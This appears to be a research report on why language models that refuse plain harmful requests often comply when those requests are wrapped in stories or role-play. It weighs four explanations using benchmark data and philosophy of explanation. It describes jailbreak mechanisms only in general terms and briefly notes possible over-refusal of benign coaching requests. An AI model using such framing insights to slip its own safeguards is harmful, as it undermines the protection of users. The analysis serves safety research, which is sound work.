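# Whether the Rival Explanations of Framing Vulnerability in Language Models Really Compete

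## Framing vulnerability and the four explanations offered for it

Chat assistants are language models (programs that continue text) trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. That training also teaches them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. But a model that refuses a plain request will often answer the same request when a user sets it in a story, gives the model a part to play, or asks about an imagined case. This fictional, role-play or hypothetical setting is called a *frame*. Frames can nest, as when a character in a story tells a story.

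*Framing vulnerability* is the drop in a model's refusals, or more broadly in its adherence to trained values, when the same request is placed in a frame. A model's responses are partly random, so framing vulnerability is measured as the rate at which the model refuses the plain request minus the rate at which it refuses the framed one. A model that never refuses anything therefore has no framing vulnerability, even if it is dangerous. The difference can also be negative, because some frames make a model refuse more.

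This report uses the example of a request, R, that a model should refuse. The content of R does not matter. In the example, a model refuses R when asked plainly, sometimes answers when the request is set in a story, and answers more often when it is set in a story within a story. This pattern is assumed, and it is tidier than most data. The nearest measurement is in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), which separated the parts of role-play prompts and found that scene-setting and task instructions were more effective at eliciting harmful answers together than either was alone. The study did not compare a story with a story inside a story.

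### Some terms

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Refusals are also generated one token at a time, and they usually open with a stock phrase of apology or inability.

Developers build such a model in two main stages, described in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In *pretraining*, they train it on a huge amount of varied material, from which it learns language, facts and styles. The result is a base model. In *post-training*, they refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones. Current assistants learn to refuse requests mostly in post-training.

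Some of the evidence comes from inside the model. As text passes through the network's successive blocks, the network keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it at every block. That list is the token's *hidden state*. A list of numbers is also a point in a space with very many dimensions, so the difference between two hidden states is an arrow in that space, and researchers call such an arrow a *direction*. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, averaged the hidden states over each set, and subtracted:

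direction = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

A new hidden state's position along this direction indicates how closely it resembles the states that harmful requests produce. This measurement shows that the model's states encode the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but testing whether that difference affects the answer requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change made to see what depends on it. Researchers can intervene on the input, the training set, or the hidden states themselves, for instance by adding a direction to the states before the model writes anything. If refusals become more common while the prompt stays the same, the edited states influence refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues edited the states at the *response start*, the last positions a model reads before it generates its answer.

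### How large the effects are

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) provides the cleanest contrast between framing and content, using a fairly mild kind of request. Kanke asked four frontier models to deflect a claim with a fallacious argument that pointed to someone else's wrongdoing, attacked the speaker, or changed the subject. The 80 claims included true, contested, and plainly false ones. Kanke put each claim into 15 prompt templates covering seven framings and sampled five answers per combination from each model, for a total of 23,990 usable answers. Two other models, blind to the source of each answer, judged whether it was a refusal.

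The claim itself made little difference to refusal rates, which ranged from 19.3% for the least refused claim to 30.3% for the most refused, averaged over models and prompts. Framing had a large effect, at least in the two models that refused at all. The table gives refusal rates for four of the seven framings.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
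| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Model acts as a debate coach teaching students | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User mentions a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| User announces an intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

These rates are for single models, while the figures for claims are averages over all four, so the two are not quite comparable. Averaging each row across the models gives refusal rates from well under 1% with the coach to about 46% with the campaign, a range roughly four times as wide as the one across claims.

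Only the coach is a frame in the sense used here, since it gives the model a role. The campaign and the announced intent are user statements about the purpose of the request, and they increase refusal. An explanation of framing vulnerability must therefore allow that unusual context does not by itself reduce refusal. It is also unclear which part of the coaching prompt is responsible for the result, because the prompt changes the role, the stated purpose and the kind of output at once. For this reason, Kanke interprets the result as sensitivity to the structure of the request as a whole.

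The coached answers may not have been failures. Depending on the model, between 89.2% and 99.1% of them named the fallacy while producing it. Giving students a labeled example may well be what a sensible assistant should do, in which case the low refusal rate under coaching is good judgment and the refusal rate for plain requests is the one that needs defending. The example avoids this complication by stipulating that R deserves refusal in every setting, but the complication still applies to the data.

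The drop is larger and harder to excuse with plainly harmful requests. Chowdhury and colleagues took requests from two standard safety benchmarks and gave them to four open models, both plainly and inside four role-play settings. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but only 0 to 10.4% of the role-play requests, averaged over the four settings. For three of the models, only the plain version included a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the missing instruction may explain some of the drop. The fourth model, Gemma, had no such instruction either way, and its refusals also fell sharply.

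Some rewordings plausibly change refusal because the model no longer notices what the user wants. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test built on requests that breach research integrity, average refusal was 79.4% for the most overt phrasing and 28.3% for the most covert, which may have hidden the misconduct from the model. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) controls for this better. It edited one feature at a time in 116 requests and checked that models still recognized the edited versions as misconduct, which they did in at least 94% of cases. Refusal rates still changed, most of all when a request to do something became a question about whether doing it was acceptable. None of these edits is a frame, but they show that a model can recognize misconduct and still help with it, a possibility that matters for all four explanations below.

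Results for the newest models are mixed. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) added a short, realistic user context, such as coursework or a defensive security job, to 50 computer-security tasks. The added context barely changed how three of the five models responded. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without added context and between 20.8% and 50.6% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request in every condition, but it helped with fewer safe requests when context was added.

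Stable refusal in a commercial product is weak evidence that the underlying model has lost its framing vulnerability. In the benchmark's main runs, providers' filters and automatic fallbacks produced 99.5% of the refusals recorded for closed models. When a filter blocks a request before the model can decline it, the refusal doesn't show what the model would have done, and all four explanations are about the model's behavior.

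### The four explanations

Two of the labels come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which examined why safety training failed on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, models that are now several generations old. One of its explanations was mismatched generalization, here called a *coverage gap*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand and carry out requests in forms it never learned to refuse. The clearest example was a request in an encoding that the model could read. For R, a coverage gap would mean that safety training contained many similar requests stated plainly but few or none inside stories.

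Their other explanation was *competing objectives*. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In the case of R, the instruction to continue the story outweighs the training to refuse. Wei and colleagues classified a widely shared role-play prompt as an example of competing objectives, although their definition of mismatched generalization does not exclude role-play.

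According to *persona attribution*, a frame around R would change which character the model takes to be speaking, and the new character may have no reason to refuse. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed that a dialogue agent is always playing some character and that the conversation keeps revising it, so a user can coax the agent into a part its designers never intended. The essay, which appeared in *Nature* that November, was mainly about base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extended the idea to models after post-training and claimed no originality for it. They proposed that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's short summary, *The persona selection model*, expresses confidence that the view captures an important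 part of how assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete.

The last explanation concerns where in the answer refusal happens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens it writes. They called this shallow safety alignment; here it is called *shallow refusal*. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models they studied, opened its response to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. If a story leads the model to open with narration instead of one of these phrases, little in its training will bring it back to refusing R.

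The papers from 2023 and 2024 tested models that have since been replaced, so their results are out of date as evidence about models in use at the end of 2026, though their labels are still used. Little of this work set out to explain fictional frames. Wei and colleagues wanted a general theory of why safety training fails. Shanahan and colleagues wanted a way of talking about dialogue agents that did not treat them as people, and Marks and colleagues wanted to predict how training shapes an assistant's character. Qi and colleagues mostly discussed attacks that tamper with the opening of an answer or retrain the model. Applying any of the four explanations to a story around R therefore takes a further inference, which is easy to make without noticing.

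All four explanations easily fit into one account of R. Safety training included few stories like this one, the instruction to continue the story outweighed the training to refuse, the model wrote as the narrator and not as the Assistant, and the answer opened with a line of narration, after which no refusal came. These claims do not obviously contradict each other. But stated this briefly, none of them would have let anyone predict that the story within a story does worse than the story, though each can be made to fit that result once it is known.

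Yet the four explanations seem to recommend different repairs. The repair for a coverage gap would be to add more framed requests to the training data, for competing objectives to change the balance between obedience and safety, and for persona attribution to make the Assistant persona steadier. For shallow refusal, Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal, and found that this often helped against the attacks they studied. A developer with limited time would want to know whether choosing one repair means assuming the other explanations are wrong. That depends on whether the four explanations answer the same question or four different ones, which their names don't settle.

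## What it means for two explanations to compete

Explanations can compete in several ways, and only the strongest of them would force a developer to choose among the four.

Two explanations stand in *logical exclusion* when they cannot both be true. If the planets move in ellipses, they do not move in circles. In *direct competition*, both can be true, but each makes the other less likely even before anyone considers the evidence. Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, give the example of a detective who doubts that Smith and Jones carried out a robbery together because they are sworn enemies. *Indirect competition* arises through the evidence. Whether a car's battery is flat has little bearing on whether its tank is empty, but either would explain why the car won't start, so a driver who finds a flat battery has less reason to suspect an empty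 tank.

The four explanations fit into a single account of R, so they do not exclude one another, and none obviously makes another less likely. If they compete, they probably do so indirectly.

### Rivals that do not contradict each other

*Competition for Evidential Support* (Harman, 1989) describes a detective, Dan, who is trying to find out how Albert died. Dan considers strangling, poisoning, a stopped heart, and a lack of oxygen to the brain. Normally he would treat strangling and poisoning as rivals, and would accept poisoning only if it explained the bruises, the color of the skin and a piece of string better than strangling did. Yet the two do not contradict each other, because a killer might have poisoned Albert and then strangled him to make sure, and either would have been enough to kill him at the same moment.

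Strangling kills by cutting off the brain's oxygen, so strangling and lack of oxygen don't compete as explanations of a death. They are earlier and later points on the same causal chain. Harman makes the same point about poisoning, and adds that Dan doesn't need to know how the poison works, as long as he allows that a fuller account of the poisoning might include a stopped heart or a brain without oxygen.

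Harman suggested that two explanations do not compete when one can "fill out" the other. But with some imagination, almost any explanation can fill out another. For example, the poisoning might have caused Albert's death by leading someone else to strangle him, which would make the strangling a step in the poisoning explanation. Harman tentatively answered that explanations compete if adding one to the other would produce a different explanation from the one the investigator had in mind. He left open how to tell filling out an explanation from changing it.

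With R, too, whether coverage gap and persona attribution compete depends on what a researcher means by "coverage gap". The researcher may mean only that safety training contained few stories, with no view on how this leads the model to answer. Persona attribution can then supply the missing step, which is that a story still moves the model out of its usual character because training included so few. But the researcher may instead mean that the model, lacking such examples, fails to notice that R is harmful when a story surrounds it. An account in which the model notices the harm and helps anyway, in character, would then be a competing explanation.

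### A test for competition

Schupbach and Glass offer a test in terms of probability, which they treat as a rational person's degree of belief. Let Pr(H | E) be the probability of a hypothesis H given some evidence E. Two hypotheses H and H' compete over E when

Pr(H | H' and E) < Pr(H | E)

Two hypotheses, H and H', compete in light of evidence E if someone who already knows E becomes less confident of H on learning that H' is true. If they become more confident, the two hypotheses support each other in light of E. The full measure of competition averages how strongly each hypothesis counts against the other given E, so competition comes in degrees. This measure splits exactly into a direct part and an indirect part.

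Their numerical example uses two independent hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.1 before the evidence E comes in. E has a probability of 0.8 if both hypotheses are true and 0.08 if neither is. Suppose E has a probability of 0.5 if exactly one is true, whichever one that is.

The result is easiest to follow with 10,000 imaginary cases. Both hypotheses are true in 100 of them, and E occurs in 80 of those. H alone is true in 900, and E occurs in 450 of those. The numbers are the same for H' alone. Neither is true in 8,100, and E occurs in 648 of those. E therefore occurs in 1,628 cases, and H is true in 530 of these, or about 33%. But among the 530 cases where E occurs and H' is true, H is also true in only 80, or about 15%, so learning that H' is true cuts the probability of H by more than half.

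Now suppose that either hypothesis alone gives E a probability of only 0.1. E then occurs in 908 cases, and H is true in 170 of them, or about 19%. Among the 170 cases where E occurs and H' is true, H is true in 80, or about 47%. Learning that H' is true more than doubles the probability of H. The table adds three other values.

| Probability of E if exactly one is true | H given E | H given E and H' | Relation |
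| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.11 | 1.00 | Allies |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.47 | Allies |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 | Rivals |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.10 | Rivals |

The two hypotheses are independent in every row, so all that changes is how well each accounts for E without the other. In general, independent hypotheses compete exactly when

Pr(E | H only) × Pr(E | H' only) > Pr(E | both) × Pr(E | neither)

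Here the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, and the break-even point is its square root, about 0.25. A hypothesis can lose support to a rival and still keep some of the support E gave it. At 0.5, the probability of H falls to 0.15, which is still above its starting value of 0.1. It falls all the way back to 0.1 only at 0.8, where one hypothesis accounts for E as well as both do.

Suppose a model refuses a request when asked plainly but answers it in a story. If a coverage gap alone would often produce this, and a change of character alone would too, then evidence for one removes some of the reason to believe in the other. If a gap does little unless the character also changes, then evidence of a gap is a reason to expect a change of character as well. To tell which is right, we need some idea of how often models fail when only one of the conditions holds, and the two descriptions don't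 include that.

Scientists have disagreed over such quantities when explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs. An asteroid impact and massive volcanic eruptions could both have happened, and neither makes the other less likely. Schupbach and Glass recount that some researchers argued against volcanism essentially because the impact could account for the evidence by itself. Critics replied that the evidence was much more probable given both than given the impact alone. Another group argued that the impact had accelerated the eruptions, which would mean the hypotheses directly support each other.

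Direct support between two hypotheses can cancel their indirect competition. In a variant of the numerical example, E again has a probability of 0.5 if exactly one hypothesis is true, and H' has a probability of 0.1 if H is false. The competition disappears once the probability of H' if H is true reaches about 0.3. With these numbers, if a coverage gap made a change of character three times as likely, the two explanations would not compete overall, even though either could often produce the failure alone.

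Harman had already objected to defining competition by probability. He argued that people who infer the best explanation use their judgments about competing explanations to arrive at probabilities, so they cannot also use probabilities to decide which explanations compete. This objection is fair in Dan's case, because his death cannot be repeated. It has less force for language models, because researchers can train several models that differ in one respect and count how often each fails. Some of the probabilities in the test can then come from experiments instead of from a prior sense of which explanation is better.

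### Accepting both rivals

Schupbach and Glass used simulations to estimate the errors that come from treating compatible explanations as exclusive. They generated random probabilities for two hypotheses and compared correct reasoning with the reasoning of someone who wrongly assumed that only one could be true. They measured direct competition between the hypotheses on a scale from −1 (each entails the other) to 1 (they exclude each other). When direct competition was above about 0.5, the mistaken reasoner picked the more probable hypothesis over 97% of the time. The reasoner did much worse at finding every hypothesis that was more likely true than false, finding below 75% of them at a direct competition of 0.3 and only 35% near −1. Similarly, a developer who assumes that framing vulnerability has one cause could correctly identify the leading cause but miss a second real one.

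Sometimes the best conclusion is to accept both of two competing explanations. Schupbach (2019), in *Conjunctive Explanations and Inference to the Best Explanation*, imagines two burglars who are sworn enemies and almost never work together. One always leaves a pendant at the scene, and the other always floods the house. If a detective finds a pendant in a flooded house, the best conclusion is that both burglars were there, even though the presence of one counts against the presence of the other.

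Two hypotheses can also compete when the most likely possibility is that both are true. Suppose H and H' have the same starting probabilities of 0.1, but E has a probability of 0.95 if both are true, 0.1 if exactly one is, and 0.005 if neither is. Once E is known, learning that H' is true lowers the probability of H from 0.59 to 0.51, so the two compete. But given E alone, the probability that both are true is 0.30, compared with 0.29 for each one alone and 0.13 for neither.

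### Henderson's defense of mutual exclusivity

Some philosophers think competing hypotheses exclude each other when properly stated. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, argues that scientists compare general theories as well as specific ones, and that the general theories are mutually exclusive even when the specific ones overlap.

Henderson's main tool is the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. One graph of the dinosaurs' extinction has a single arrow, from the impact. Another adds a second arrow, from the eruptions. Setting the strength of the second arrow to zero makes the two-arrow graph fit the same data as the one-arrow graph, so the one-arrow theory looks like a special case of its rival. Henderson replies that a graph is distinct from the set of predictions it can generate. The two graphs represent different causal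 structures, and the world has only one of them.

The same issue arises with curves. A straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a parabola of some kind" can never be less probable than "the curve is a straight line," yet scientists often prefer the line. The philosopher Bengt Autzen objected that Henderson's distinction does not remove the overlap, since a process that produces a straight line still fits the general description of a parabola. Henderson replied that the general theories concern which processes are possible. For example, the parabolic theory of a chemical reaction allows a second kind of reaction to occur, however slightly, which the linear theory rules out.

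This works well when the theories include a claim about what is absent. For example, "the impact alone" excludes "the impact and the eruptions." But Schupbach and Glass had already considered a similar rewording, in which each hypothesis names the *primary* cause of the extinction, and had answered that it substitutes different hypotheses for the ones scientists were comparing. The original hypotheses, that an impact occurred and that eruptions occurred, are compatible and can still compete. In *Jonah Schupbach and David Glass's Conjunctive Explanations*, a review of the book containing Henderson's argument, Weinberger (2024) singles out Henderson's analogy between statistical and causal models as needing further discussion.

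Applied to framing vulnerability, Henderson's argument yields mutually exclusive alternatives, but these are whole causal graphs rather than the four explanations. Each of the four candidate causes either has an arrow to the failure or doesn't, so there are 16 possible graphs, ignoring arrows among the causes, and only one can be correct. Persona attribution is a cause in eight of them, and a coverage gap is also a cause in four of those eight. The explanations would exclude one another only if their proponents claimed to have found the sole cause, and Wei and colleagues, who named two of the four, proposed them together.

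Henderson's graphs still help researchers decide when to add a cause. The two-arrow graph can fit more patterns of data, so its probability is divided among more of them. The Bayesian comparison she describes therefore favors the one-arrow graph if both account for the data equally well. A researcher who wants to add a change of character as a second cause, alongside a coverage gap, needs results that the gap alone predicts poorly.

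### Dividing the credit between causes

If several causes are at work, the question of how much of the failure each one produces sometimes has no answer. Mackie (1965) discussed a house fire that started with a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Together these conditions were sufficient, and the others would not have started a fire without the short circuit. Novick and Cheng (2004) make a similar point about a match, which lights only if there is oxygen, and hold that most causes in the real world work in combination like this.

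The table shows why the effect of such causes cannot be divided into separate shares. It gives invented rates at which a model answers a framed request with only cause A, only cause B, both or neither. The total effect is always 80 percentage points.

| How the causes combine | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Lost by removing A | Lost by removing B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
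| They add up | 0% | 50% | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 30 points |
| They work only together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80 points | 80 points |
| Either can work alone | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 20 points |

When the causes add up, the losses from removing each one sum to 80 points, and it makes sense to attribute 50 to A and 30 to B. When they work only together, removing either one eliminates the whole effect, and the losses sum to 160. When either can work alone, the remaining cause still produces some of the effect, and the losses sum to only 50. Averaging over the order in which the causes are introduced would make the shares sum to 80 in every case, with 40 points for each of two jointly necessary causes. But that is a convention for splitting the total, since neither of those causes produces any effect by itself.

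This limits what a researcher can conclude from a successful repair. Suppose a developer adds stories to the safety training and the model goes back to refusing R inside them. The coverage gap was necessary for the failure in that model, but the instruction to continue the story may have been just as necessary, and changing the balance between obedience and safety might have worked equally well. An unsuccessful repair is also hard to interpret, because a second cause may be enough to keep the failure going. To find out how two causes combine, a researcher has to test the model with neither cause, each cause alone, and both together. Chowdhury and colleagues found that scene-setting and task instructions elicit more harmful answers together than either does alone, which is a reason not to assume that the effects of a frame's parts add up.

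### Explaining the same fact

Two explanations may also fail to compete because they explain different facts. Lipton points out in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but that normally only the spark explains it. People usually want to know why the room is on fire now when it was not a minute ago, and the oxygen was there both times. If an identical spark had just failed to start a fire in a chamber without air, the oxygen would explain the difference.

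Van Fraassen (1980) writes in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that "an explanation is an answer to a why-question." On the *contrastive* view of explanation, such a question has the form "Why this rather than that?", and the alternative is part of what needs explaining. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa gives the example of Jane, who did well in chemistry. The question of why Jane rather than John did well needs a different answer from the question of why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Khalifa also notes that both van Fraassen, a leading critic of inference to the best explanation, and Lipton, a leading defender of it, have supported the contrastive view.

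Framing vulnerability is a difference between how a model responds to a framed request and how it responds to the plain one. The model's training is the same in both cases, so a coverage gap can explain the difference only because training covered one form of the request and not the other. When we ask instead why one model answers the framed request and another refuses it, the prompt is the same, and a difference in training data can be the whole explanation.

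Two more questions are easy to confuse: why the model started to answer instead of refusing, and why, having started, it continued instead of stopping. Shallow refusal directly explains why the model continued, because it implies that safety training did little to affect the later tokens. It is a much weaker explanation of why the model started. On this account, safety training had its main effect on the first few tokens, so something else must explain why the story got the model past them.

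By the test for competition, two explanations do not compete if they address separate facts and neither affects the fact the other explains. Suppose a change of character raises the probability of an opening without a refusal from 0.1 to 0.8, and shallow refusal does the same for the probability that the model then continues. If neither affects the other step, the probability of getting both an opening and a continuation is 0.64 when both explanations are true, 0.08 when exactly one is, and 0.01 when neither is. Since 0.64 × 0.01 equals 0.08 × 0.08, the degree of competition is zero.

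That result depends on the two steps being separate, and under persona attribution they may not be. A character with no reason to refuse at the start may also have no reason to stop later. Persona attribution would then also offer an explanation of why the model continues, and it could compete with shallow refusal on that question even if the two are unconnected in explaining how the answer began.

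## Levels of analysis and the argument that the four accounts are compatible

The four accounts may each answer a different question about framing vulnerability, in which case all of them could be right. Cognitive scientists and biologists have long sorted questions about behavior into *levels of analysis*, although they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system means studying it at three levels. The *computational* level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the system represents information and what steps it takes to solve the problem. The *implementation* level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

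Marr's example was a cash register, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) work through at each level. At the computational level, the register adds prices. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recall that addition is the right operation because it gives the same total whatever order the cashier scans the items in, as shoppers expect. At the algorithmic level, the register might represent prices in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. A decimal register adds the rightmost digits first and carries a one to the next column when they come to ten or more. At the implementation level, the same steps could run on gears or a silicon chip.

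For language models, Ku and colleagues begin with the training objective, because developers chose it and so know what it is. A model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is common text, even if frequency is irrelevant to the task. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, a number that appears less often in writing.

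At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow methods from psychology for studying how people represent things. When they gave GPT-4 the names Julia and Ben and a list of words to pair with them, it often matched Julia with home and weddings and Ben with offices and management. When they asked it directly whether women are poor managers, it answered cautiously and advised against stereotyping. At the implementation level, researchers record a network's hidden states and replace some of them to see what changes.

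The scheme fits neural networks less neatly than cash registers. Ku and colleagues concede that these networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out that in one sense we already have an answer at every level: engineers understand the hardware, the software is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and developers wrote down the training objective. Yet nobody can predict all of a model's abilities from these facts. We still don't know what training produced inside that software, so we have to ask Marr's questions again about that.

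### How a behavior works and how it came about

Marr's levels describe a system as it is now. Biologists also ask how a behavior came to exist. *The levels of analysis revisited* (MacDougall-Shackleton, 2011) traces the best-known division to Ernst Mayr, who separated *proximate* causes, which act within an animal's lifetime, from *ultimate* causes, which act over evolutionary time. Niko Tinbergen asked four questions about any behavior: how it works, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved, and what it is good for. Paul Sherman treated Tinbergen's questions as levels of analysis. Other researchers use the term for a scale from whole animals down to cells and molecules.

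MacDougall-Shackleton prefers Mayr's division and illustrates it with birdsong. The claim that male birds sing in spring to attract mates does not conflict with the claim that they sing because their testosterone has risen, and both could be true or both false. In *Leveling with Tinbergen*, Bergman and Beehner say it makes no sense to ask whether chimpanzees eat fruit because they like the sweet taste or because it gives them energy to survive, since one answer does not rule out the other. They credit Tinbergen's framework with preventing many unproductive debates of this kind.

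### The compatibility argument

A similar argument could end the debate over framing vulnerability:

1. Framing vulnerability is one phenomenon.
2. Each of the four accounts answers a different question about it.
3. Correct answers to different questions do not exclude one another.
4. So the four accounts are not rivals.

The table shows how the accounts might be sorted.

| Account | Question | Level |
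| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage gap | What did safety training include? | Development (Tinbergen) |
| Competing objectives | What does the model trade off? | Computational (Marr) |
| Persona attribution | Which character does the model take to be speaking? | Algorithmic (Marr) |
| Shallow refusal | Where in the answer does refusal act? | Implementation, loosely (Marr) |

The last row, which places shallow refusal at the implementation level, is the weakest. An account at that level would have to identify which parts of the network produce refusal at a given position in an answer, and the position itself is not a physical part of the network. Shallow refusal is also partly a claim about what safety training changed, so it could be grouped with the coverage gap under development.

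The table also mixes two schemes, because Marr's levels have no obvious place for training history. Using one scheme throughout gives a different result. In Tinbergen's terms, competing objectives, persona attribution and shallow refusal all concern how the behavior works, since each describes what happens when a trained model reads and answers a prompt. In Mayr's terms, all four accounts are proximate if training counts as part of the model's lifetime. Whether the accounts answer different questions depends on how finely we divide those questions, and that choice doesn't determine whether they conflict.

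### What the argument leaves open

Framing vulnerability may not be a single phenomenon. Different processes could produce the same drop in refusals in different models or in response to different frames, and only measurements can show whether they do.

Each account can also span more than one level. He et al. use deception by AI systems to show that a single word can cover questions at all of Marr's levels. At the computational level, they ask what function deception serves and what in the input determines whether a model lies. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they ask which circuits carry this out. "Competing objectives" can also describe different levels. One researcher may mean that developers rewarded two things that sometimes conflict, while another means that the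 trained network compares two internal signals each time it reads a prompt. The first claim could be true and the second false, so two people who both accept the competing objectives account may disagree about how the model works.

True statements never contradict each other, whatever questions they answer, so the premise that correct answers do not exclude one another does little to show that the four accounts are compatible. The argument must show that the answers researchers have proposed can all be correct at once, and a difference in level does not guarantee this.

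Explanations at different levels can still conflict. Suppose one engineer says that a cash register adds, and another says that it sums each column of digits but never carries. They are describing different levels, but they cannot both be right, because an algorithm has to compute the function claimed for it. A register that never carries would give 81 for 27 + 64 instead of 91. He and colleagues describe how the problem narrows the search for algorithms and how the physical parts limit which algorithms can run.

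The same conflict can arise over R. If competing objectives means that the model weighs the harm in R against the instruction to continue the story, and a coverage gap means that the model fails to notice the harm, then the two accounts conflict, because weighing the harm requires some representation of it. This is so even though the table puts the accounts at different levels.

Bergman and Beehner say that an explanation at one level cannot exclude an explanation at another. This is more plausible for the fruit-eating chimpanzees than for the register, because the energy in fruit does not determine how a chimpanzee's brain makes fruit attractive. But even in biology, the levels are not independent. MacDougall-Shackleton argues that an account of what a behavior is for can set criteria that any account of its mechanism must satisfy.

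Bergman and Beehner also challenge the separation between levels. They argue that advances in biology have joined mechanism, development and evolution into one chain of causes. A gene inherited long ago affects how a brain grows, and how the brain grows affects which neurons fire today. They would distinguish only between a behavior's causes, which come before it, and its consequences, which come after. All four accounts of framing vulnerability would then be about causes.

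The accounts can be compatible if they describe different points on one causal chain, as strangling and lack of oxygen were in Harman's example, but someone has to show that the chain exists. A coverage gap might cause a change of character, or the character might change for unrelated reasons, such as what the model learned about fiction in pretraining. We can't tell which is true by putting the gap under "development" and the character under "algorithm".

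Accounts can conflict across levels, and they can also be compatible within a level. MacDougall-Shackleton's example of compatibility within a level is ZENK, a gene that becomes more active in parts of a songbird's brain when the bird hears its own species sing. One hypothesis is that these parts store memories of songs. In support of it, the response in zebra finches is related to how accurately the birds learned their song, and young finches respond more to their tutor's song than to an unfamiliar one. Another hypothesis is that the response reflects attention. In support of this one, moving the loudspeaker increases the response to the same song, and females raised in isolation respond more than females raised with tutors.

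Both hypotheses concern how the brain works now, and both could be correct. They may still compete indirectly, because either could explain a strong response to a tutor's song, just as either a flat battery or an empty tank could explain why a car won't start. The final step of the compatibility argument therefore does not follow.

MacDougall-Shackleton also reports that anonymous reviewers had dismissed both hypotheses as lacking a mechanism, because nobody knew what was happening in the cells and molecules. The reply was that researchers can test a hypothesis at a higher level even when their knowledge of a lower level is incomplete. The same defense applies to persona attribution, since researchers can test whether a change of character affects refusal before they know which parts of the network represent the character.

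### A test for two descriptions of one process

People who say that the accounts describe one failure at different levels are claiming that the descriptions fit the same process, which is a stronger claim than compatibility. *Causal abstraction* makes this stronger claim precise. A simple model, such as an algorithm, is a causal abstraction of a complicated one, such as a neural network, when the two respond to matching interventions in matching ways.

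Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network first adds *a* and *b*, and then adds *c* to the result. The test has three steps:

1. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3). The intermediate sum is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6), where the intermediate sum is 9. Insert this 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) in place of the 3. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
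3. Do the same in the network. Find the place that supposedly holds the intermediate sum, copy its state from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), and let the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 12.

This kind of swap is an *interchange intervention*. One successful swap is weak evidence, because other algorithms can give the same number. The table shows what the network would output after a swap into the run on (1, 2, 3), depending on what the chosen place holds.

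| What the place holds | State copied from (4, 5, 6) | State copied from (4, 5, 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* + *b*, to which the network adds *c* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c*, to which the network adds *a* | 12 | 13 |
| The final total | 15 | 16 |
| *a* + *b*, but no later step uses it | 6 | 6 |

Copying from (4, 5, 7) can distinguish the first two rows, but copying from (4, 5, 6) cannot. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs. Three whole numbers from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. Researchers usually test a sample of these pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

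In the last row, the swap shows that the network does not rely on the sum, which someone who only recorded its states would miss.

The general condition, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) puts in similar terms, is that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm:

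translate(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) include steering among the methods for studying language models that fit this framework. Steering covers interventions like those of Chowdhury and colleagues, who added a direction to a model's hidden states.

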